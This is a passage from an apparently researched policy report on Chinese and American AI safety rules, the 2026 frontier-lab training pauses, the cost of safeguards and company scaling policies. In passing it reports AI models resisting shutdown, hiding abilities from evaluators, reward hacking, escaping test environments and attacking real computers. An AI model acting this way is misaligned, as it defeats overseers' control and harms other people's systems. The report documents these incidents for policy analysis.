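Brookings says China's AI industry talks less about AGI than its American counterpart, but describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. Liang said in 2024 that AGI was DeepSeek's goal. In September 2025, Wu called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, says Tang Jie, a co-founder of the developer Z.ai, has also recently discussed AGI in public.

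The companies' models are better evidence of their interest in AGI than interviews are, because founders seeking investment have a reason to sound ambitious. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a huge general-purpose model, and a company interested only in putting AI into factories and phones would have little need to build one. But a general-purpose model is also a commercial product, so releasing one doesn't prove that the developer expects AGI soon.

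Officials could restrain these companies. Jernite and colleagues point out that the state influences developers through its investments, permits and control over which services may launch. It has let them pursue AGI while directing most of its own effort towards adoption and chips. In an article quoted by the Russian news site The Insider, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between major powers. That view is compatible with expecting a long contest, which Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China calls "a decade-long play" over whose technology developing countries use, who writes the global rules and whose industries gain most.

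The evidence is consistent with the Chinese government wanting capable AI that doesn't rely on foreign technology, and with some Chinese companies wanting AGI. It does not show that the government is racing to build AGI first. The companies' aims matter for safety even if the government doesn't share them, because the companies decide how much testing to do.

### The binding rules

China has no single AI law. Its binding rules mostly cover services that companies offer to the public, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most of them.

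Since March 2022, China has regulated algorithms that recommend, rank or filter what people see online. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) within ten working days of launch. The filing describes the type of algorithm and its use, and includes the company's own safety assessment. It does not involve testing for dangerous abilities. Users must also be able to turn off personalised recommendations.

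China's measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers generated text, images or other content to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data and train the people who label it. Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register. Under a 2024 technical standard, the assessment includes putting sample questions to the model, which must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The forbidden material includes calls to overthrow the state, violence and discrimination. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

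Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms under the measures. But the duties apply only when a company offers a service to the public, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without being subject to them. Zhao thinks that just publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service.

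Since September 2025, China has required companies to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and to add a hidden one to the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. A provider can leave off the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility, but it must keep a record for at least six months. The rule helps people recognise fakes, but it does little about someone who runs an open-weight model at home and ignores it, and it doesn't limit what a model can do.

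Since July 2026, a Chinese rule on **human-like services** has covered AI companions and other services that offer "continuous emotional interaction". AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that providers must intervene when a user is at high risk, for example of suicide, and get help from a guardian or emergency contact. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent. Tutoring programs and office assistants are exempt.

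Another rule comes closer to regulating development. In April 2026 ten government bodies and other institutions told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin. Outside experts must also review some high-risk projects. But a review at the start cannot catch an ability that emerges during training, and the committees belong to the organisations whose work they review.

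Chinese law lacks several proposed safeguards for frontier models. It does not require companies to take extra precautions once a model reaches a given level of ability, to give outside evaluators continuing access to their laboratories during training, or to publish the results of safety tests. A 2025 rule requires them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that they need not tell the public.

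### The voluntary framework

The most detailed Chinese document on frontier risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, is not binding. TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, published it on September 14, 2026. The framework sorts risks into flaws in the technology itself, dangers in how people use it, and wider effects on society, and lists technical and administrative responses to each.

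TC260 describes many risks that would be familiar to an American safety researcher, including models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of test environments to attack real systems. It also wants research on shared international rules for catastrophic risks. It warns that users can strip the safety mechanisms out of open-weight models and that a developer cannot repair every copy, but it also criticises closed models because outsiders find them hard to audit.

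Other AI safety risks in the framework reflect the government's own concerns. One is American-style export controls, which could cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, notes that the framework also covers threats to the state's ideological security. A Chinese official and an American one could therefore agree that AI safety is urgent while having rather different dangers in mind.

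The practical advice is most specific for AI agents. According to OhmyNews, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve risky actions, and operators should cancel an agent's credentials when they retire it. The framework has five levels of risk, and companies can test new products in regulatory "sandboxes" where some mistakes are excused. Zhao says the framework calls for developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no legal right to be present.

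TC260 wants development and security to get equal weight, yet it calls AI innovation and development the "first priority".

Guidance like this can become binding later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as a possible preview of technical standards and regulations. This may already be happening with agents. In May 2026 three government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and officials have begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says it would be the first of its kind in the world. Until the standard takes effect, following TC260's advice on deceptive models is voluntary.

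### Whether China has comparable restrictions

China requires registration and a security assessment for public chatbots, which refutes Trump's claim on CBS that the country has no guardrails. US federal law requires neither. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts think their country already has fairly comprehensive rules, and ask why a country without even a basic federal framework should lead the discussion on safety.

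A narrower version of his claim is easier to defend. If Congress required frontier laboratories to admit outside evaluators, or to stop training when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, American companies would bear a burden that Chinese law does not impose on their competitors. But the United States has no federal rule of either kind, so China's lack of one does not put American companies at a disadvantage today.

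Chinese rules and American proposals also address different risks. Chinese rules mainly cover illegal content, fraud, privacy and harm to users, while the proposals that worry American developers mainly concern models escaping or helping someone build a weapon. A Chinese model could pass every content test and still be good at breaking into computers. Political censorship restricts developers and is sometimes expensive for them, but it would not stop an AI agent from attacking a hospital.

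### How the 2023 rules changed

The generative AI measures are the best opportunity to see whether competition loosened Chinese rules, because the CAC published a draft in April 2023 and the final version three months later. Officials weakened several requirements in between:

| Subject | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
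| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truth and accuracy | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Security assessment | All generative AI services for the public | Only services that can influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Illegal answers | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no deadline |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public in China cannot use the service |
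| Users' real names | Required | Not required |

No developer could have met the draft's first two requirements, because language models sometimes invent facts and nobody can check billions of web pages. Dropping them did more to make the rules workable than to make AI dangerous. The research exemption matters more for frontier safety, because a model can do harm before its release, as happened when agents attacked Hugging Face.

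Rivalry with the United States is a poor explanation for the timing. ChatGPT came out five months before the draft, and the American chip controls a month before that, so officials already knew about both when they wrote the stricter draft. Companies and legal scholars complained after it was published. More ministries also joined the CAC in issuing the final rules, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry, whose main jobs are growth and technology. China's recovery from the pandemic was faltering that spring, which gave them a strong reason to object to anything that might hold back a new industry.

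Competition may still have had some influence. The final version added chips to the technologies in which it encourages Chinese companies to innovate independently, probably in response to the American controls. Officials who want growth may also want it partly to keep up with the United States, so it is hard to separate growth from competition as a motive.

Both versions of the rules required content to reflect "socialist core values" and banned calls to overthrow the state, because the government wanted political control. Officials also kept the content tests that delayed some companies' releases, which they could have dropped if catching up with OpenAI had been their overriding aim.

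The rule on AI companions is a useful comparison because the two countries have much less at stake there. Officials softened this rule too. The December 2025 draft covered all human-like AI and would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user was in danger. The final version covers only emotional services and lets the company choose how to intervene, though it is stricter than the draft about children. Chinese regulators apparently publish demanding drafts, listen to industry and relax requirements that companies can't easily meet, whether or not there is an American rival. That makes it harder to attribute the changes of 2023 to rivalry.

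### The missing AI law and the effect of DeepSeek

The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the plan for 2025. Since then, officials have preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws. The revised Cybersecurity Law, for example, has a clause on AI, but AI Safety in China found that the clause created no new legal requirements.

In April 2026, a group at Nanjing University became the third group of legal scholars to publish a model AI law. It is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the others, and leaves most details to later regulations. It would ban uses such as large-scale unlawful surveillance and put stricter duties on AI in fields such as health care, hiring and the courts. The same month, two articles in state media argued against a general AI law, saying among other things that it would be too rigid for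 a technology that changes so fast.

That reason would apply even without an American competitor. But the law disappeared from the plan in the year that DeepSeek's R1 convinced many people that China could catch up, so rivalry may have contributed. Records of officials' internal discussions would be much better evidence than the timing, but none are public. China still regulates AI without a general law, and its rules on labelling, ethics reviews and AI companions all came after R1.

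*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that after R1, the Chinese government put more emphasis on economic growth, the spread of AI and self-sufficiency, but also began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. In February 2025, a month after R1, a group of leading Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association mainly represents China in discussions abroad, and Singer and colleagues saw no sign that it would test frontier models at home.

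After the success of DeepSeek's R1, Chinese officials kept existing safeguards, added rules for AI products and wrote more about frontier risks. This suggests that success did not make them reckless. They left training mostly unregulated, perhaps for fear of falling behind, but the evidence for that motive is thin.

Rivalry has more clearly led China to tighten some of its rules. Besides holding back imports of Nvidia's H200, the government has introduced export controls on AI. Concordia AI reported on the export controls in *AI Safety in China* in October 2026 and did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models. Controls like these protect national security and independence, but they don't make a model less likely to deceive its users.

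### What researchers and companies publish

Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. But only five of China's ten leading developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) had published safety results alongside any release over the past year.

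The research firm SemiAnalysis counted individual releases and found much less safety reporting. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it examined 857 models that nine companies had released since 2021. The companies had published model-specific safety results for 31 of them, and for nine of those by launch day. This is compatible with Concordia's count of five companies, which would include a company that published results for only one model in a hundred.

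SemiAnalysis's percentage probably makes current practice look worse than it is, since it covers years when few companies anywhere published such tests. SemiAnalysis also gave no American figure for comparison. More worryingly, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Companies may have run these tests privately, but outsiders can't tell.

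More papers do not necessarily make products safer. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but those against loss of control had stagnated. Money is part of the problem. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent safety groups in China have almost no funding, partly because charities need government approval and must accept the Communist Party's leadership. China would therefore have few independent evaluators to place in AI laboratories even if the law required it.

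The government could pay for such work or demand more from companies. In 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by the head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a government research institute has invited companies to register for its tests. Concordia belongs to the TC260 group, which gives it a close view of Chinese policy but also a reason to stay on good terms with policymakers.

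### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry responded within two days. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, as saying that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would serve no one's interest. The next day Guo sounded more concerned about safety. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he called on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control".

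Zhao reads the first reply as an objection to how Amodei described China, not as a position on any particular way of slowing down. That seems right, because Amodei had combined his proposal with tighter chip controls. An agreement to slow down would also appeal less to the country that is behind. If both countries halved their pace, a gap in ability that China might have closed in one year would take two years to close.

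Others in China have rejected a slowdown more directly. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, said that "Development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gao also wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy, according to Faisal (2026) in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Chinese executives have generally not called for a slowdown either, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

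None of this requires a race to AGI, since a government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth would also refuse to slow it down. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) quotes Xi as saying at the Shanghai AI conference in July that he wanted AI to gallop "with both speed and stability". In practice Beijing has been more willing to delay products than research. Schaefer says Beijing is ready to slow the release of models, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in September, but no Chinese rule limits how quickly a laboratory may train its next model.

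## What safeguards cost companies, and which rivals they fear

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work in 2026 because of safety problems. The two OpenAI pauses with exact published lengths lasted 25 days in total. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by four months at the narrowest. The pauses equal about 12 per cent of the average gap and 20 per cent of the smallest.

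### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practises tasks by trial and error and earns a reward for success. Developers call each task and the software around it an environment. A model can learn to earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

The summer's pauses followed incidents in which models attacked real computers during security tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then checked its records and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into real systems. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

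OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe most of the pauses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause.

| Company | When (2026) | What stopped | How long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
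| Anthropic | February | Nothing, but it discarded some training of Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking | Three days of training lost | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Not stated; service returned in stages | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Summer | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
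| OpenAI | Summer | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on August 18 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Not stated; over by August 31 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to October 1 | The Tribune |

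OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, then unreleased, because its tests could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in the company's safety policy. The reason was unrelated to Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the policy required the slowdown, and this may have been the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over such abilities.

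The pauses gave the companies time to find problems. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using, for faults from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work. In September OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found ways to reach the internet. One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

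### Why days of pause are not days of lead

The pauses were less complete than headlines suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations throughout August. Anthropic stopped its riskier environments but not all training. If a 25-day pause halts work that accounts for 40 per cent of a company's progress, it delays the company by about ten days.

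A one-time pause sets a company back by a fixed amount of time, even when progress is accelerating because AI helps to build its successors. The delay might compound if the company also loses something it can't get back, such as customers whose money would have bought chips, or researchers who leave. The delay can also shrink, because chips that arrive during the pause are available when training restarts, giving the company more compute for the next step than it would have had on the old schedule.

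Another difficulty is that a pause at one company doesn't necessarily reduce the country's lead. If OpenAI stops for 11 days and Anthropic doesn't, OpenAI loses ground to Anthropic, but the best American model may be as good as it would have been without the pause. August was a better test of a national slowdown because both companies had stopped some RL, though Google, Meta and xAI were still free to continue.

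With those qualifications, the pauses probably delayed the United States by between zero and one month, a small part of a seven-month lead. A company that had to repeat such pauses every quarter would use up far more of that lead.

### What testing and monitoring cost

Researchers use the terms "safety tax" and "alignment tax" for the money, time or performance that developers give up to build a system safely. The clearest recent figure comes from OpenAI, which now runs automated monitors on its frontier models while they are being trained or tested with tools. The monitors use about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity they check.

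We can convert that into time using the growth in compute. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, so it takes about eight weeks to grow by a fifth. Monitoring everything its chips do would therefore put OpenAI about eight weeks behind where it would otherwise be. Monitoring half would put it about four weeks behind, which is still slightly longer than the two dated pauses together, so routine monitoring may delay companies more than the pauses that made the news. The delay wouldn't keep growing if the percentage of extra compute stayed the same, and that percentage may fall. Anthropic says the first version of its filters against weapons-related requests, in early 2025, added about 24 per cent to the compute needed to run a model, and a redesigned version a year later added about 1 per cent.

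Some safety work makes up for its cost by improving the product. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on human feedback in 2022, the models did slightly worse on some standard tests, though the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary training text. But people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Anthropic's freeze may also have made up for its cost, because a model learns nothing useful from a broken task.

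Companies can spare staff for safeguards more easily than compute. In April Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and most teams had finished by early summer. Even if each engineer costs $1 million a year, three months of their time comes to about $38 million, compared with the nearly $10 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Anthropic probably lost more from the new features that its product teams stopped building in the meantime than from the engineers' time.

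Audits and reports matter more for future law. Leading proposals in Congress include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Little public data exists on what these would cost a frontier developer. The best-known official estimate, published by the European Commission in 2021, put the cost of complying with its AI Act at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. That is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price, but the Commission had in mind products such as software for screening job applicants. The cost of an audit doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of training the model. A team of 50 auditors at $1 million each would cost about 0.1 per cent of what Anthropic spends on compute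 in a year.

Delay is the main burden that safeguards place on a frontier developer. Anthropic's own policy asks outside reviewers to comment on some of its risk reports within 30 days, but the company can release a model before they finish, so the review need not delay the release. A law that made the company wait for the same review could use up as much as a month of a seven-month lead, unless the reviewers started before the model was finished.

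### The $600 billion estimate

Opponents of state AI laws often cite a much larger estimate, that federal preemption of those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. The estimate comes from *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (November 2025), by Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CCIA is a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, and those companies would have fewer rules to follow if Congress preempted state laws.

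About $39 billion of the total comes from cheaper government contracts. Wagener assumes that AI makes workers 15 per cent more productive, a figure from CCIA's own research, and that preemption would raise AI use among professional services firms by 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 per cent gain on $1.3 trillion of contracts over ten years. He also assumes that competition would force contractors to pass the whole gain on to the government.

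The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and this estimate has a serious flaw. Wagener starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. He multiplies each year's extra output by 17.3 per cent, the average share of GDP that the government collects. But Penn Wharton forecast the effect of generative AI as a whole. Wagener credits all of it to preemption, which in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy if state laws stayed in force.

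Penn Wharton's own estimate is lower. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it projects that generative AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, though it warns that any such projection is premature. CCIA's estimate for a change in the law is therefore 50% higher than Penn Wharton's estimate for the technology itself.

Wagener's assumption about contractors allows a rough correction. If preemption raised AI use by 20 per cent across the economy, and the gains rose in proportion, preemption would account for $94 billion to $112 billion of the tax revenue. The lower figure treats Penn Wharton's forecast as the result with preemption, and the higher one treats it as the result without. Adding the savings on contracts would bring the total to between $133 billion and $151 billion, about a quarter of the published number. This total still depends on the 20 per cent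 figure, for which Wagener gives no evidence.

Wagener's estimate of the savings has also more than doubled in six months, to $600 billion. In May, his paper for CCIA, *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), put them at up to $269 billion. It assumed that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to growth each year, worth $120 billion, and counted $120 billion for each of ten years. But growth accumulates, so the economy would be $120 billion larger in the first year, $240 billion larger in the second and $1.2 trillion larger in the tenth. Counted that way, the May assumptions would have produced about $1.1 trillion of tax revenue instead of $204 billion. The higher estimate reflects a new method and a different forecast, not new evidence about the effects of state laws.

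Under state AI laws, a company that sells the same software in 50 states may have to adapt it and pay lawyers to read each new statute, and conflicting rules could keep it out of some states. Legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count. An estimate of what these laws cost would have to identify the ones that change what companies do and subtract the harm they prevent, but Wagener does neither. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the savings depend on CCIA's own assumptions.

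Crenshaw, arguing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, cited a forecast that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. The forecast was made before the law was due to take effect. The law mainly addresses discrimination by automated systems, so even if the forecast were accurate, it would be little help in estimating the cost of testing a frontier model.

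CCIA says preemption would also help the United States "beat China in the AI race", but it doesn't calculate the effect on the US lead. Its figures cover how quickly accountants and consultants adopt AI. A patchwork of rules on hiring software would do little to slow OpenAI's research, and requiring OpenAI to test a model for hacking ability would add no paperwork for accountants.

### What the companies promise about competitors

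Several AI companies have written policies that let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. The wording of these policies may indicate which rivals the companies fear, since a company that mainly feared China might be expected to name it.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Until 2026 it implied that the company would stop training and releasing models if it could not keep the risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that commitment. The company argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

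An appendix sets out what the company will still do, depending on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until its lead is gone.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
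- If one competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

For now, a model counts as "highly capable" only if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic names neither China nor any company in the policy. Whether the first promise applies depends on the nearest competitor, which for Anthropic is usually another American company. The second promise requires evidence about every competitor, so one secretive laboratory close to building such a model would be enough to release Anthropic from it. Major Chinese developers publish so few safety tests that whether the second promise applies could depend on them.

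Earlier versions of the policy also let Anthropic loosen its rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that a footnote in the 2023 version allowed this in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing on a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this to any developer about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent precautions. DeepSeek released R1 three months later, so alarm over R1 cannot explain the change. Anthropic also said that in such a case it would press the US government to regulate, which works best against American companies, although Washington could also restrict foreign models.

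One of the 2026 changes is particularly hard to explain by fear of China. Anthropic had planned to reach a security standard that would stop foreign governments from stealing a model's weights. It now recommends that standard for the whole industry without promising to meet it alone. A Chinese laboratory that obtained stolen weights would close the entire American lead at once, so a company worried above all about China would have reason to keep the promise. The effort required is a likelier explanation, since Williams and Freund report that even the current level of security took a great deal of work.

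Anthropic had another reason for the rewrite besides competition. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive precautions, which gave the company an incentive not to admit it. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, came to see the new version as more honest, and they note that it keeps all the precautions already in place. But they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies, many of which they had modelled on Anthropic's. Anthropic kept the appendix in the version it issued in July.

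OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company might adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause is weak because the other developer's safeguards set the minimum. If someone released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective.

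OpenAI's clause does not mention China, though a month earlier the company had stressed Chinese competition when it asked the White House for lighter regulation. Conditions in two other 2025 frameworks do not single out China either. Google DeepMind's similarly makes its precautions depend partly on whether other organisations adopt them. Under Meta's, the test was whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a risk counted for less if existing tools already allowed it.

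The lack of a named competitor is weak evidence, because company lawyers would avoid naming any competitor in a public document, and "another frontier AI developer" includes DeepSeek. The texts do show that the companies left themselves free to respond to any competitor, including one in San Francisco.

### American rivals and Chinese ones

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in The Korea Times, writes that AI executives often cite China as the reason they can't slow down, but that "the fiercest pressure comes from one another". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that during the pauses OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to look responsible, but neither wanted to slow down so much that customers left for the other's better model. Both were also reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars,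 so losing a quarter to a pause would be expensive.

Neither company mentioned China when it described its summer pauses. Both stopped work without asking Chinese laboratories for anything, which would be strange if they believed that a few weeks could decide the contest with China. They may simply have feared their own models or what regulators would do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions.

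A company's attitude to a national rule is a better guide to which rival it fears. If every American developer had to wait a month before releasing a model, none would lose customers to another American developer, but all would lose a month to Chinese ones. A company that mainly fears its American rivals should therefore welcome such a rule, while one that mainly fears China should oppose it unless China accepts the same. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and both companies had endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter within hours of its publication. This suggests that they mainly fear domestic rivals. The evidence isn't conclusive, because endorsing a mechanism is easier before it exists and binds anyone, and the letter asked for international coordination, which could include China.

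The argument that Chinese models set the pace is mainly about price. Customers won't pay much for an American model once a free Chinese one does the same job, so American companies have to keep releasing better ones. The cost of a delay depends on where Chinese progress comes from. If Chinese developers would match an American model on a fixed date through their own work, a company that releases it two months late can charge high prices for five months instead of seven. If they need to see and copy the American model first, the delay holds them back too, and the company still gets its seven months. Chinese developers do some of both, so the cost lies between these two cases.

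An American AI company loses more business to an American rival than to a Chinese one because the American rival's product is a closer substitute. A bank that wants the best available model for finding flaws in its software can switch from OpenAI to Anthropic immediately. If it switched to a Chinese model, it would have to settle for the quality of an older model, and it might not trust the model with the work. For simpler jobs, such as answering customers' questions, the Chinese model may be the closest competitor. The evidence therefore suggests that American companies are under more pressure from one another at the frontier, and that Chinese competition affects the prices of models just behind it.

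Chinese open-weight models also give companies a more specific reason to weaken safeguards against misuse, because a filter achieves less once anyone can download a similar model without one. OpenAI's clause describes this situation. The reasoning doesn't apply to the precautions behind most of the 2026 pauses, because a badly sealed test environment lets OpenAI's agents attack other people's computers regardless of what DeepSeek has released.

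## Whether rivalry with China changed American AI rules

The clearest sign that rivalry with China has weakened an American AI safeguard came in spring 2026, when Trump called off the signing of an order on government testing of frontier models, saying he did not want to endanger the lead over China. The version he signed 12 days later cut the testing period from 90 days to 30. Other factors better explain most of the other major decisions since 2024, and several of those decisions added safeguards.

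| Decision | Effect on safeguards | Did the deciders cite China? | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Blocked new ones | No | Objections to the bill's design; business opposition |
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Loosened | Not when they promised it | Party politics; dislike of regulation |
| Senate's 99–1 vote on state laws, July 2025 | Kept state laws in force | The losing side did | Child safety; states' powers |
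| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Added new ones | Not as a main reason | Fear of catastrophes; no federal law |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Tried to weaken state laws | Yes, as "adversaries" | Defeat in Congress; dislike of "woke" AI |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Proposed limits on state laws | It stressed American leadership | Industry's wish for one set of rules |
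| Order on testing frontier models, June 2026 | Added voluntary tests, for a shorter time than planned | Trump did, when he called off the first version | Lobbying by technology executives |
| Suspension of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Tightened for 18 days | Only through an unnamed source | A jailbreak; a feud with Anthropic |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Added voluntary audits | Not clearly | Attacks by AI agents that summer |
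| FRONTIER Act's move to floor preemption, November 2026 | Would protect stricter state laws | Not for this change | The Democrats' election victory |

The table cannot include safeguards that officials never proposed, where fear of China may have mattered most.

### The bill Newsom vetoed and the one he signed

SB 1047 would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to California's attorney general and to be able to shut their models down. The attorney general could also have held developers liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

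In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom objected that the bill chose which models to cover by their size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention China, although the industry's campaign against the bill had.

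Newsom's silence on China is more informative than a mention would have been, because he could have cited China to justify his decision whatever his real reasons were. He was worried about California losing AI companies, which could move to Texas as easily as to China. He wrote in his message that the state has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for protecting California's place as the industry's global hub.

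In September 2025 Newsom signed a different frontier bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. DeepSeek had released R1 after he vetoed SB 1047 and before he signed SB 53. If Chinese progress made officials drop safeguards, he should have become less willing to sign. SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 did, and R1 may have helped to keep it modest. But SB 53 also uses a compute threshold, which Newsom had criticised a year earlier. He seems to have cared more about the burden on companies than he indicated in his veto message.

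### Biden's order and DeepSeek's R1

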